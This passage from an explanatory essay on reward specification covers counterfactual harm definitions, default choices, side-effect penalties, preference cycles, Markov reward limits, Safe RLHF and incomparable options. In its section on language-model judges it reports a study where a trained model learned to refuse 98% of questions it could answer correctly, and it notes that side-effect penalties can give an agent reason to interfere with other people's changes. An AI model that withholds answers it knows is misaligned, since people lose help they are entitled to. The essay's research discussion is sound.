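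The 90% is a large share of a very small expected harm. With the paper's formula and parameters, expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10.4 points, so λ has to be very large before the dose changes much. The model counts only symptom relief as utility, so the drug's side effects don't count as harm. The calculation also assumes a particular link between a patient's response at one dose and the same patient's response at zero, which could not be observed in the trials. The study shows that the method can be applied to a realistic model and that harm can be reduced with little loss of symptom relief, but it is weak evidence about how much harm current prescribing causes.

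### Choosing the default

The verdict on an action can reverse when the default changes. In the two-treatments example, the model that gives treatment 2 a harm of 0.10 also gives these values:

| Action | Harm if the default is no treatment | Harm if the default is treatment 1 | Harm if the default is treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
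| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

A hospital that already uses treatment 2 and takes current practice as its default would therefore count treatment 1 as the harmful option, because treatment 2 would have cured some of the patients who die after treatment 1.

Richens and colleagues regard this dependence on a default as a strength, because ordinary talk about harm also assumes one. If Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, the default is no gift, so she has failed to benefit him but hasn't harmed him. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, so keeping them harms him. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default, and one seems hard to devise, since the choice depends on what people owe each other. Labellers who assume different defaults without saying so would give conflicting labels for the same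 case.

A default that changes with current practice raises another problem. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes a hypothetical choice between three ways of managing tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes and their ranks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 keep a latent infection (4) | 3.5 |
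| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant disease (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop disease resistant to the weaker drugs (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A hospital that started with no treatment and switched whenever a change helped at least as many patients as it harmed would move to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are worse than no treatment by the same test.

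This objection applies to measuring harm by the number of people harmed. Richens and colleagues also count how much each person loses, which removes the cycle. Under their objective, a switch must raise average utility by more than λ times the harm to be accepted, so a series of accepted switches can never lead back to the start. But if the ranks in the table are the utilities, all three averages are equal and every switch harms someone. The hospital would then keep doing whatever it was already doing for any positive λ.

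Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful only if it lowers average utility. This definition ranks treatments consistently once someone has set the utilities, and it requires no guesses about individual patients. But it also makes treatments 1 and 2 equally good again, the result Richens and colleagues set out to avoid.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs whatever Alice did, so under the basic definition she did not harm him. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Richens and colleagues deal with it by measuring harm along chosen causal paths. They keep Eve's behaviour as it actually was, with Eve stealing nothing, and change only Alice's. Bob would then still have his clubs, so Alice's theft counts as harm.

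However, someone has to choose which causal paths count. In one case from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals $1 from Bob and thereby stops Eve from stealing $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot reach him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The two cases have the same causal structure, but most people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues therefore measure harm by the direct effect of the theft but the total effect of the shooting. That may match people's judgements, but a developer writing a training objective would have to make this choice in advance for every such case.

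Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a rival definition that needs no choice of path. It uses a default level of utility instead of a default action. An action harms someone if

- the person ends up below the default utility, and
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

One test for causation changes the action while allowing any other fact to stay as it actually was. Suppose Alice robs Bob, and Eve would have robbed him if Alice had not. Eve did not in fact rob Bob, so that fact can be held fixed, and Alice's theft counts as the cause of his loss. For failures to benefit, the outcome is compared with a default utility, which reflects what the person could expect. A waiter who gets no tip falls below that default in the United States, but not in a country without tipping.

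They also apply the definition to a self-driving car that swerves into a safety fence, injuring its driver, to avoid a worse crash with a stationary car. If the car could only swerve or carry on, it harmed the driver but did not "strictly harm" him, because the alternative was worse. If it could also have alerted him, and he would have steered clear, it strictly harmed him. They use this phrase differently from Richens and colleagues. The definition shows that the dispute is about which options the car had, but it doesn't settle who is right.

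Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can never be harmful under the definition of Richens and colleagues. A doctor who follows the guidelines and sets off a rare, severe allergic reaction has surely harmed the patient, yet following the guidelines is an obvious choice of default. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that in this case it should be no treatment. The reply works, but it requires deciding whether the doctor caused harm before choosing the default.

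The rival definition also has counterexamples. Suppose a soldier is drowning. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier is shot dead. A rescue would have saved him if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, so the officer's inaction counts as harm under the rival definition, even though he could not have prevented the death. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), which extends the rival definition to amounts of harm, compares an action with each available alternative and uses the comparison that shows the most harm. Treatment 1 then counts as harmful, because treatment 2 would have saved some of the patients who died.

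The definition of Richens and colleagues is probably easier to use for training an AI system, because it gives an expected value that an optimiser can work with. Checking the rival definition means searching through alternatives and combinations of facts, which becomes impractical when there are many. The rival definition is better suited to judging a single incident afterwards.

### Why outcome data can't settle the amount of harm

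No trial can observe both outcomes that the definition compares, because a patient can't both take a treatment and go without it. Even a perfect trial can only set limits on the share of patients who die when treated but would have lived untreated. That share can't exceed the share who die when treated, 20%, or the share who survive untreated, 50%. The trial data for both treatments are therefore consistent with any rate of harm from 0 to 20%. The claim that treatment 1 is harmless comes from the description of how it works.

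When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest penalising the upper limit of the harm. This guarantees at least the intended caution, but it gives both treatments a harm of 20% and so does not distinguish between them. If tests showed who was allergic and who would survive the disease untreated, the outcomes for each type of patient would be predictable and ordinary records would reveal the harm. This would require extra testing, and for many harms no such test exists.

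A deeper difficulty is that there may be no fact about what would have happened. In *Russian roulette* (2024), Gelman and Mikhaeil consider a choice between a gun with six chambers and a safer one with seven, each holding a single bullet. If the six-chamber gun is the default and the two results are independent, switching saves 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 of players and kills 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 who would have lived. With λ above 0.2, the harm-penalised objective ranks the six-chamber gun higher, even though it kills more players.

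One of their repairs treats each result as a matter of chance rather than a fixed fact about the player. Everyone's chance of survival then rises from 5/6 to 6/7, so the switch harms nobody. The same repair changes the two-treatments example only if survival without treatment is also a matter of chance. If some patients' constitutions guarantee that they would survive untreated, treatment 2 still lowers their chance of survival from 100% to 80%.

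*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends penalties of this kind by applying the same numbers to a bail decision. In its example, 86% of people arrested would not be rearrested under cash bail, compared with 83% under release. The paper argues that the supposedly absurd preference for the lower figure no longer looks absurd when it means choosing release. That seems right, but the penalty then depends on the setting, so a single λ for every task would be hard to justify.

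### Penalties on side effects

Some researchers try to discourage unwanted changes without considering whom they harm. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proposes relative reachability, a method that penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would be under a baseline. The reachability of a state is the highest average of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps taken to reach it and γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach again has a reachability of 0.

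Attainable utility preservation penalizes the agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. The idea is that an action with large effects on many goals probably also affects the one people care about. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends this method to arbitrary scoring functions and adds a way to adjust the penalty's weight during use, with a guarantee on how often violations occur.

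These methods also depend on a baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, they penalize the agent for changes that would have happened without it, such as a colleague cancelling her own booking, which gives the agent a reason to prevent those changes. If the baseline is doing nothing, the agent avoids that penalty, but the methods also don't penalize the shop clerk who never hands over the clubs.

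The penalties are easier to compute than counterfactual harm, because they require neither a person's utility nor a guess about what would happen to the same person under two actions. But they measure change instead of loss. Cancelling a booking may incur only a small penalty, because the booking is easy to restore until the meeting starts, while a permanent cure can incur a larger one because the patient can't return to being ill. And if the agent computes the penalty from the probabilities of what follows each action, it can't distinguish the North hospital from the South one either.

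### Language models that reason about alternatives

The theorem still applies to a language model judge that considers what would have happened otherwise before it gives a score. If the judge is fixed and reads only the context, the action and the outcome, its score depends only on those three things, however it reasons. It would read the same records in North and South and give the same average scores.

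A judge can do better if it also receives evidence about what causes outcomes, such as allergy test results, and if developers update that evidence when conditions change. Its score then depends on a causal model, as the theorem requires, but that model must be accurate.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, point out that a language-model agent's actions are implicit in the text it writes, so it is hard even to define what the agent would otherwise have done. Changing individual words often gives a poor comparison, so they propose reasoning about high-level features of an action instead. A judge assessing a reply that gives bad medical advice would have to decide whether the alternative is better advice, a refusal or no conversation at all.

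Judges may also react to how an action looks instead of comparing outcomes. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral dilemmas, includes cases where models are told to minimise total harm. Models followed this instruction more readily when they would cause harm indirectly, by using a lever, than when they had to act directly, such as by taking someone's organs. Reluctance to cause direct harm may be welcome in a deployed system, but a judge with the same habit would overstate the harm of direct actions and understate the harm of inaction.

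A judge's mistaken beliefs can carry over to the policy. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) trained a model against a judge that had rejected eleven of twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states. The trained model refused 98% of new questions of that kind, although it answered 94% correctly when the researchers blocked "I don't know". The study tested questions of fact rather than harm, but a judge that wrongly believed a whole class of patients would have recovered without treatment might teach a policy to withhold treatment from all of them.

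None of these experiments measured whether a judge estimates counterfactual harm correctly, and observing its choices may not be enough to find out. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm an AI system expects from a decision under its own internal model, and finds that the system's observed behaviour determines this only approximately. In simulations, developers can check the judge's estimate more directly by rerunning the same case with the same random events but a different action, then comparing the estimate with what happens.

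## Rankings that a single number cannot express

Even a reward model that receives every relevant fact, including what would otherwise have happened, has to give each output a single number. Some rankings cannot be expressed this way, however many labels developers collect.

### Cycles among consistent people

Suppose labellers compare three summaries of the same report. They prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. Let a, b and c be the three scores. If developers collect the same number of comparisons for each pair, the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to a is proportional to

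(σ(a − b) − 0.7) + (σ(a − c) − 0.3)

When all three scores are equal, the slope for a is −0.2 + 0.2 = 0, and the slopes for b and c are zero too. The best fit therefore has equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair, as with the three flats.

The result also depends on how often developers compare each pair. If they compare A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, the best fit puts A about 0.32 above B, with C halfway between. A now outranks C, although 70% of labellers prefer C to A. If the starting policy produces all three equally often, training with β = 0.1 makes A 5 times as common as C and 25 times as common as B.

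A group can produce a cycle even if every member has a consistent ranking. Suppose the labellers fall into three equal groups with these rankings:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each preference therefore has a two-thirds majority.

If every labeller has a consistent ranking, the preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" can't all have more than two-thirds support. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three, so their percentages add up to at most 200%. A cycle with 70% support for each preference adds up to 210%, so at least one labeller in ten would need to have cyclic preferences. Alternatively, the developers may have combined the labels. If they record the majority verdict of three labellers, a two-thirds preference becomes 20/27, or about 74%.

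### Training a policy to win comparisons

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the single score and work with comparisons throughout. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a pairwise preference model, which gives the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one output to another.
2. Define one policy's win rate against another as the average of these probabilities over outputs sampled from both.
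3. Look for the policy whose lowest win rate against any rival is as high as possible.
4. To approximate it, sample one output from the current policy and one from a rival policy, and use the predicted probability that the first wins as the reward. In one version, the rival is a blend of the current policy and the starting policy.

Every policy wins exactly 50% of the time against a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. A theorem about two-player games shows that some policy, called a Nash equilibrium, can guarantee at least 50% against any rival.

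In the 70% cycle, a policy that always produces A wins only 30% of the time against one that always produces C. The equilibrium is a policy that produces each summary a third of the time. Any summary wins (50% + 70% + 30%) / 3 = 50% of the time against it, so no policy beats it more than half the time.

The Bradley-Terry scores are all equal here, so training on them does not change how often the policy produces each of the three summaries. If the starting policy already produced them equally often, Nash learning would give the same result. If it produced A 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, Bradley-Terry training would keep those proportions, even though a policy that always produced C would be preferred to it 64% of the time. Nash learning would move the policy towards equal shares.

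Munos and colleagues also argue that Nash learning responds more smoothly to small changes in who the labellers are. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size produce a two-thirds cycle. Maximising the fitted reward yields a policy that produces only one output when one group makes up 32.3% of people instead of 33.3%, and only a second output when that group is slightly larger than the others. With the smaller group, the Nash policy still produces each output between 32% and 34% of the time. But this comparison ignores the KL penalty. With β = 0.1 and a starting policy that produces each output equally often, reward maximisation with the smaller group would make the first output only about 1.2 times as common as the second.

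Nash learning also doesn't find a summary that people like better, because there isn't one in the cycle. With the three groups above, always producing A gives one group its favourite and another its last choice. The even mixture gives everyone a one-third chance of getting each summary.

### Scores that can represent a cycle

A pairwise preference model has to read every pair, so ranking 100 candidate outputs takes 4,950 readings. Its prediction can also change when the two outputs swap places. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each output a list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest version of their general preference model, output i gets two numbers, uᵢ and wᵢ, and

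log-odds that people prefer i to j = uᵢwⱼ − wᵢuⱼ

The model processes each output once. Swapping i and j only changes the sign of the formula's result, so the probabilities for the two orders always add up to 100%. If w equals 1 for every output, the formula becomes uᵢ − uⱼ, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

The two numbers for each response can be drawn as an arrow on a page. The log-odds of i being preferred to j are then the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from i to j. Three arrows of length 0.99, spaced 120 degrees apart, give log-odds of 0.85 for A over B, B over C and C over A. That is ln(0.7/0.3), so the model reproduces the 70% cycle. The model only describes the preferences, so developers still need a method such as Nash learning to decide what the policy should do about them.

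A further problem appears if people also prefer a fourth summary, D, to all the others. One arrow beats another only if the second lies within the half-turn anticlockwise from it, and A, B and C don't fit into any half-turn. Longer lists of numbers make room for D in this case. But Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for any fixed length, some cycle leaves no room for an output that beats all its members. They therefore add an ordinary score r to the cyclic part:

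log-odds that people prefer i to j = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + (uᵢwⱼ − wᵢuⱼ)

D can now have a high r while the other three still form a cycle. Huang and colleagues fitted all three kinds of model to the same dataset of 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a model picks the best of four answers.

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | Best general preference model | Best combined model |
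|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The gains are small, and some may be noise. When Huang and colleagues removed individual parts of the combined model, accuracy sometimes rose, by up to 0.58 points. The benchmark tests whether a model can pick the best answer, so a higher score isn't evidence that the model has captured real cycles. The experiments that did contain cycles used artificial ones, which the researchers built from ratings of several qualities.

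A clean split between ranking and cycle requires the arrows to average to zero. In one trained model their average was about (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic part may also contain some of the ranking, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

### How common cycles are

There is little direct evidence on how often people's judgements of AI outputs form cycles. Munos and colleagues note a long-running dispute over whether individuals have cyclic preferences at all. Ordinary preference datasets can't settle it, because they rarely include all three comparisons between the same three outputs. Datasets in which each labeller ranks several outputs don't help either, because a ranked list can't contain a cycle.

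Counting cycles can also mislead. If labellers are indifferent and answer at random, the three comparisons among three responses form a cycle a quarter of the time. A fair test would need many labels for each pair and would check whether cycles occur more often than chance predicts.

More evidence exists for AI models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured the choices of 20 models and found that more capable models had fewer preference cycles. The correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67 on Quora questions. Models that strongly favoured options in a particular position were more likely to produce cycles. Excluding those models, the correlation was −0.60 on Quora and only −0.25 on GDPval, a set of professional tasks. More capable models also had stronger preferences, so they may have produced fewer cycles partly because they gave fewer near-random answers. *Pairwise or Pointwise?*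 (2025) looked for cycles in the verdicts of Llama 3 judges on two public datasets, and varied the order of the options to reduce position bias.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the group explanation to a single AI model. It proposes that the model uses several consistent orderings at different times, and that the cycle appears only when researchers pool its answers. If so, separating the orderings would be more informative than fitting a cyclic score to the pooled answers.

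The case for replacing Bradley-Terry scores rests mostly on theory and constructed examples. A developer who suspects cyclic preferences could check for them before changing the training method by collecting all three pairwise comparisons for each of a few hundred sets of three outputs.

### Rewards added up over steps

Other difficulties arise when a system takes a series of actions. Developers usually give a reward at each step and train the policy to maximise the expected total, often multiplying later rewards by a discount factor γ. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened before.

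Suppose an assistant sends a team an update every Monday and every Thursday. The team wants one by email and the other by chat but doesn't mind which is which. If the state is the day and the action is the channel, a Markov reward assigns four numbers, and they satisfy

(Monday email + Thursday chat) + (Monday chat + Thursday email) = (Monday email + Thursday email) + (Monday chat + Thursday chat)

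The left side adds up the scores of the two acceptable plans, and the right side adds up the scores of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable plans therefore can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies both Thursday rewards by the same factor.

This is a version of an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), where an agent must take each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They also sampled random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no Markov reward that could express them, but random tasks are weak evidence about the tasks people would want. They also provide an efficient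 algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it requires a complete description of the environment.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study three kinds of task under a stricter test, which requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. A Markov reward can always make one chosen policy optimal if that policy picks one fixed action in each state. But training rarely reaches the optimum, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too.

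**Several objectives.** If a task combines several rewards, a single reward can reproduce its ranking only if the task amounts to a weighted sum of them. Apart from trivial cases, a single reward therefore cannot express strict priorities, maximising the worst of several scores, or maximising one score once another has reached a threshold.

**Aversion to risk.** A cautious person might prefer a guaranteed total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average, 5.5. Valuing totals by their square roots produces this preference, because the guaranteed total is then worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a discount factor γ of at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can turn every total into its square root, or apply any other curved function that keeps the totals in order. The proof covers all conceivable sequences of states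 and actions. A suitable reward may exist in a particular environment where many of those sequences are impossible.

An instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" concerns what the agent could do, not what it does. A suitable reward exists for any one environment, but in general no single reward works in all of them. Writing a reward for a particular environment requires working out in advance which states allow a return. Side-effect penalties based on reachability include this calculation in the objective.

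### Strict priorities and limits on harm

Developers may want safety to take strict priority over helpfulness, so that helpfulness decides only between equally safe policies. Such a ranking conflicts with continuity, an axiom of expected utility theory that requires that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Let A be a helpful answer with no risk of harm, B an unhelpful answer with no risk of harm, and C a harmful answer. Strict priority ranks them in that order. Suppose a gamble gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The gamble is worse than B whenever p is below 1, even at 0.999999, because it carries some risk of harm, but it is better than B when p is exactly 1, because it is then the same as A. No value of p makes the gamble and B equally good.

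If every answer were either certainly safe or certainly harmful, and developers only ranked individual answers, they could put safety strictly ahead of quality by subtracting a large enough number from the score of each harmful answer. This doesn't work when answers carry different degrees of risk. If the penalty for harm is a million points and a better answer earns one extra point, maximising the expected score accepts any added risk of harm below one in a million. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but never to zero.

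People probably do not want safety to take strict priority over usefulness when risk comes in degrees. Almost every answer carries some risk, so a policy that followed this rule exactly would give up any amount of usefulness for the slightest reduction in risk. A large but finite penalty for risk may describe what people want better than the rule they state.

A limit on average harm violates a different axiom, independence, under which mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, should not change which one is better. Suppose the aim is maximum helpfulness with a harm rate of at most 1%. A cautious policy has a harm rate of 0% and a helpfulness of 1, while a bold one has a harm rate of 2% and a helpfulness of 10. The cautious policy is better because the bold one exceeds the limit. Mixing each of them half and half with a policy that always refuses, which has a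 harm rate and a helpfulness of 0, reverses the order. The bold mixture has a harm rate of 1%, which the limit allows, and a helpfulness of 5, compared with 0.5 for the cautious mixture.

### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent a preference if and only if the preference meets five conditions.

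Four of the five conditions come from expected utility theory: independence, continuity, transitivity (which excludes cycles) and completeness, which requires that any two options be ranked, even if only as equally good. The fifth is that adding the same step before two possible futures may weaken someone's preference between them but must not reverse it. The team breaks this condition because it prefers chat on Thursday after an email on Monday, but email on Thursday after chat on Monday.

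| Preference | Condition it breaks | Can adding history to the state repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| One update by email, one by chat | Time condition | Yes |
| Valuing a total by its square root | Time condition | Yes |
| Cycle among three summaries | Transitivity | No |
| Strict priority for safety | Continuity | No |
| Limit on average harm | Independence | No |

When only the time condition fails, the fix is simple. Bowling and colleagues note that the reward for a step can be the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history before it. If the assistant's state includes the last channel used, a reward of 1 for switching is enough. If totals are valued by their square roots, the state must include a running total, and a step that raises it from 4 to 9 earns √9 − √4 = 1.

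A reward model that scores a whole conversation already has this history, so the time condition matters mainly when developers score steps separately. The conditions on cycles, priorities and limits apply in both cases. A reward that depends on history is harder to learn, because there are far more histories than states and so fewer examples of each. This is one reason Abel and colleagues restrict themselves to Markov rewards. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that Markov rewards fit easily into existing algorithms and that the range of possible designs is much wider without them.

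Bowling and colleagues extend the repair to an agent that penalises variance. A richer state may reproduce that agent's best policy in a given case, but it can't reproduce the whole ranking, because the ranking violates independence. Suppose the objective is the average minus three times the variance. A certain 1 beats a certain 0, so independence requires an even chance of 1 or 0 to beat a certain 0 as well. Instead, the even chance scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 and loses.

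They also answer the objection that people are often irrational by distinguishing a person's goals from the resulting behaviour. If one labeller's cycle is a mistake, a model should smooth it out. This answer is less convincing for the three groups, because nobody in them made a mistake. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) goes further and questions whether goals should always satisfy the five conditions, especially when some options may be incomparable.

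### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Using several scores changes little if developers then add them up. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a model to rate answers on 19 qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. A second network reads the prompt and sets the weights for combining these ratings, so safety can count for more when a question is dangerous. The separate ratings help developers see why an answer scored well, but the policy still receives one number per answer, and single scores can't represent cyclic preferences.

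*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) keeps the scores for helpfulness and harm separate for longer. Labellers mark each answer as safe or harmful, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. They then compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model R learns from the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model C learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safe-or-harmful labels. The labels push C below zero for safe answers and above zero for harmful ones, so zero marks the boundary between them, which comparisons alone could not set.

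Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues consider this too hard to enforce and limit the average cost instead. Training maximises

average of R − λ · (average of C + d)

where d is a safety margin that the developers choose. The training procedure raises λ when the average cost plus d is above zero and lowers it when it is below.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, adding new adversarial prompts from the second round on. The share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the labels more consistent, with agreement of 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% for a single overall question.

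The method still comes close to using a single score. In the idealised problem, with a KL penalty and a policy free to assign any probabilities, the best policy under the limit is also the best policy for R − λC with λ fixed at its final value. The advantage is that nobody has to guess λ, because training finds it. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and all did worse. That may show that adjusting λ during training helps, or only that none of the seven was close to the right value.

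Limiting the average cost also lets safe answers offset harmful ones. If 90 answers have a cost of −2 and 10 have a cost of +10, the average is −0.8. The limit is then met when d is 0.8 or less, even though a tenth of the answers are harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) instead counts an answer as safe only if its own cost is at most zero. Counting only positive costs would stop the offsetting but would probably make the policy refuse more often.

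*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a version that meets the limit with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes other successors, including one that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. Its own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates its answer.

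All these limits depend on the cost model being right. In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified only about 85% of test answers as safe or harmful, so a policy could meet the limit with answers whose harm it had missed. Dai and colleagues also tested only single replies, and extending the method to longer conversations would again require deciding how much history each score should cover.

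## Options that people do not rank

Developers who make labellers pick the better of two outputs assume that people can rank any two options. This assumption, called completeness, is a condition of Bowling and colleagues' theorem.

Suppose someone asks an assistant to draft a message to a friend whose café is failing. Draft A frankly explains what the friend got wrong, and draft B comforts the friend. A labeller might think the drafts are equally good, that they can't be compared, or that neither is fit to send, but a forced choice between A and B doesn't record any of these judgments.

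If 50 of 100 labellers pick draft A over draft B, they might all be choosing at random, either because they consider the drafts equally good or because they cannot compare them. Alternatively, half might firmly prefer the franker draft and half the more comforting one. The fitted score gap is ln(50/50) = 0 in all three cases. Asking the same people again would reveal a divided group, because people with firm preferences would repeat their answers, but it would not distinguish labellers who consider the drafts equal from those who cannot compare them.

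Labellers who think neither draft is fit to send have to pick the less bad one, and Bradley-Terry scores have no zero point to show that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that people voted "both are bad" in 17.1% of 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots.

### The small-improvement argument

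Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang both use a small-improvement argument to show that such cases exist. Suppose the man thinks that neither draft is better. Draft A+ is A with one clumsy sentence repaired, so it is slightly better than A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B. But the man may deny that A+ is better than B, because one repaired sentence doesn't settle whether his friend needs frankness or comfort. If he does, he can't think that A and B are equally good.

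A single score can't represent the view of someone who prefers A+ to A but doesn't rank either against B. If A and B have equal scores and A+ scores higher than A, then A+ also scores higher than B.

Suppose 90% of labellers prefer A+ to A, but they split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit puts B halfway between A and A+. It predicts that A+ beats A 76% of the time, A+ beats B 64% of the time, and B beats A 64% of the time. If the starting policy produces all three equally often, training with β = 0.1 makes A+ about 320 times as common as B, although labellers split evenly between them. This is a specification failure, because more labels of the same kind would not change the scores.

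### Why people might have no ranking

**Incommensurable values.** Frankness and comfort may have no common measure, in which case no exchange rate between them is correct. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) takes this idea from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin and applies it to AI training. On this view, better data can't reveal the right weights because there are none. But people can still compare some options that involve different values. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) points out that people easily rank preventing the Holocaust above eating a piece of cake.

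**Parity.** Chang argues that A and B are comparable but stand in a fourth relation, "on a par", which is neither better, worse nor equal. Suppose a dreadful comforting draft is clearly worse than A, and someone improves it in tiny steps until it becomes B. Chang argues that no tiny step could make a draft stop being comparable with A, so B must be comparable with A. The argument's weak point is that similar reasoning seems to show that removing one grain at a time never destroys a heap of sand.

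The philosopher John Broome holds that "better than" is vague, like "bald", so in borderline cases it is neither true nor false that A+ is better than B.

**Ignorance.** There may be a correct ranking that the man doesn't know. Wang calls this a minority view and disagrees with it, but doesn't argue against it. Wang does distinguish hard choices from a lack of information about consequences. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a student had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, and Wang argues that the student would find the choice hard even if he could predict every consequence. This doesn't rule out ignorance altogether, because the student could still not know how much each consequence matters.

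Opponents of incomparability can use this last point against the small-improvement argument. Someone who is unsure which draft is better will also be unsure whether A+ beats B, so their hesitation doesn't show that no ranking exists. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) also reports a common defence of completeness, that "people, in the end, make choices". But a choice doesn't reveal the reason for it. As Wang notes, someone who books a holiday in Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred it, picked arbitrarily, or formed a preference after further thought.

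A more practical objection is that people may not notice small differences. Suppose labellers have a single score in mind but notice a difference only when it exceeds 1. If draft A scores 0, B scores 0.6 and A+ scores 1.2, they will prefer A+ to A but find B indistinguishable from both. B then looks incomparable to the other two, even though the labellers' score ranks all three drafts.

Developers can test this explanation by slightly improving both drafts, A and B, to make A+ and B+. Suppose labellers prefer each improved draft to its original, but don't prefer A+ to B or B+ to A.

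- A+ is more than the threshold above A but not more than the threshold above B, so B must score higher than A.
- B+ is more than the threshold above B but not more than the threshold above A, so A must score higher than B.

These conclusions contradict each other, so no single score with a fixed threshold fits the answers. The answers might still reflect ignorance, if people find it harder to compare drafts of different kinds. Giving labellers more information or time would help to check this. If the labellers then settle on a ranking, the original problem was an estimation failure.

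### Representing an incomplete ranking

Suppose each draft has separate ratings for candour and comfort, and the man accepts any weight on candour between 0.4 and 0.6, with the remaining weight on comfort. Draft E is brutally frank.

| Draft | Candour | Comfort | Score with weight 0.4 | Score with weight 0.5 | Score with weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| A+ | 8 | 5 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
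| B | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| E | 9 | 0 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

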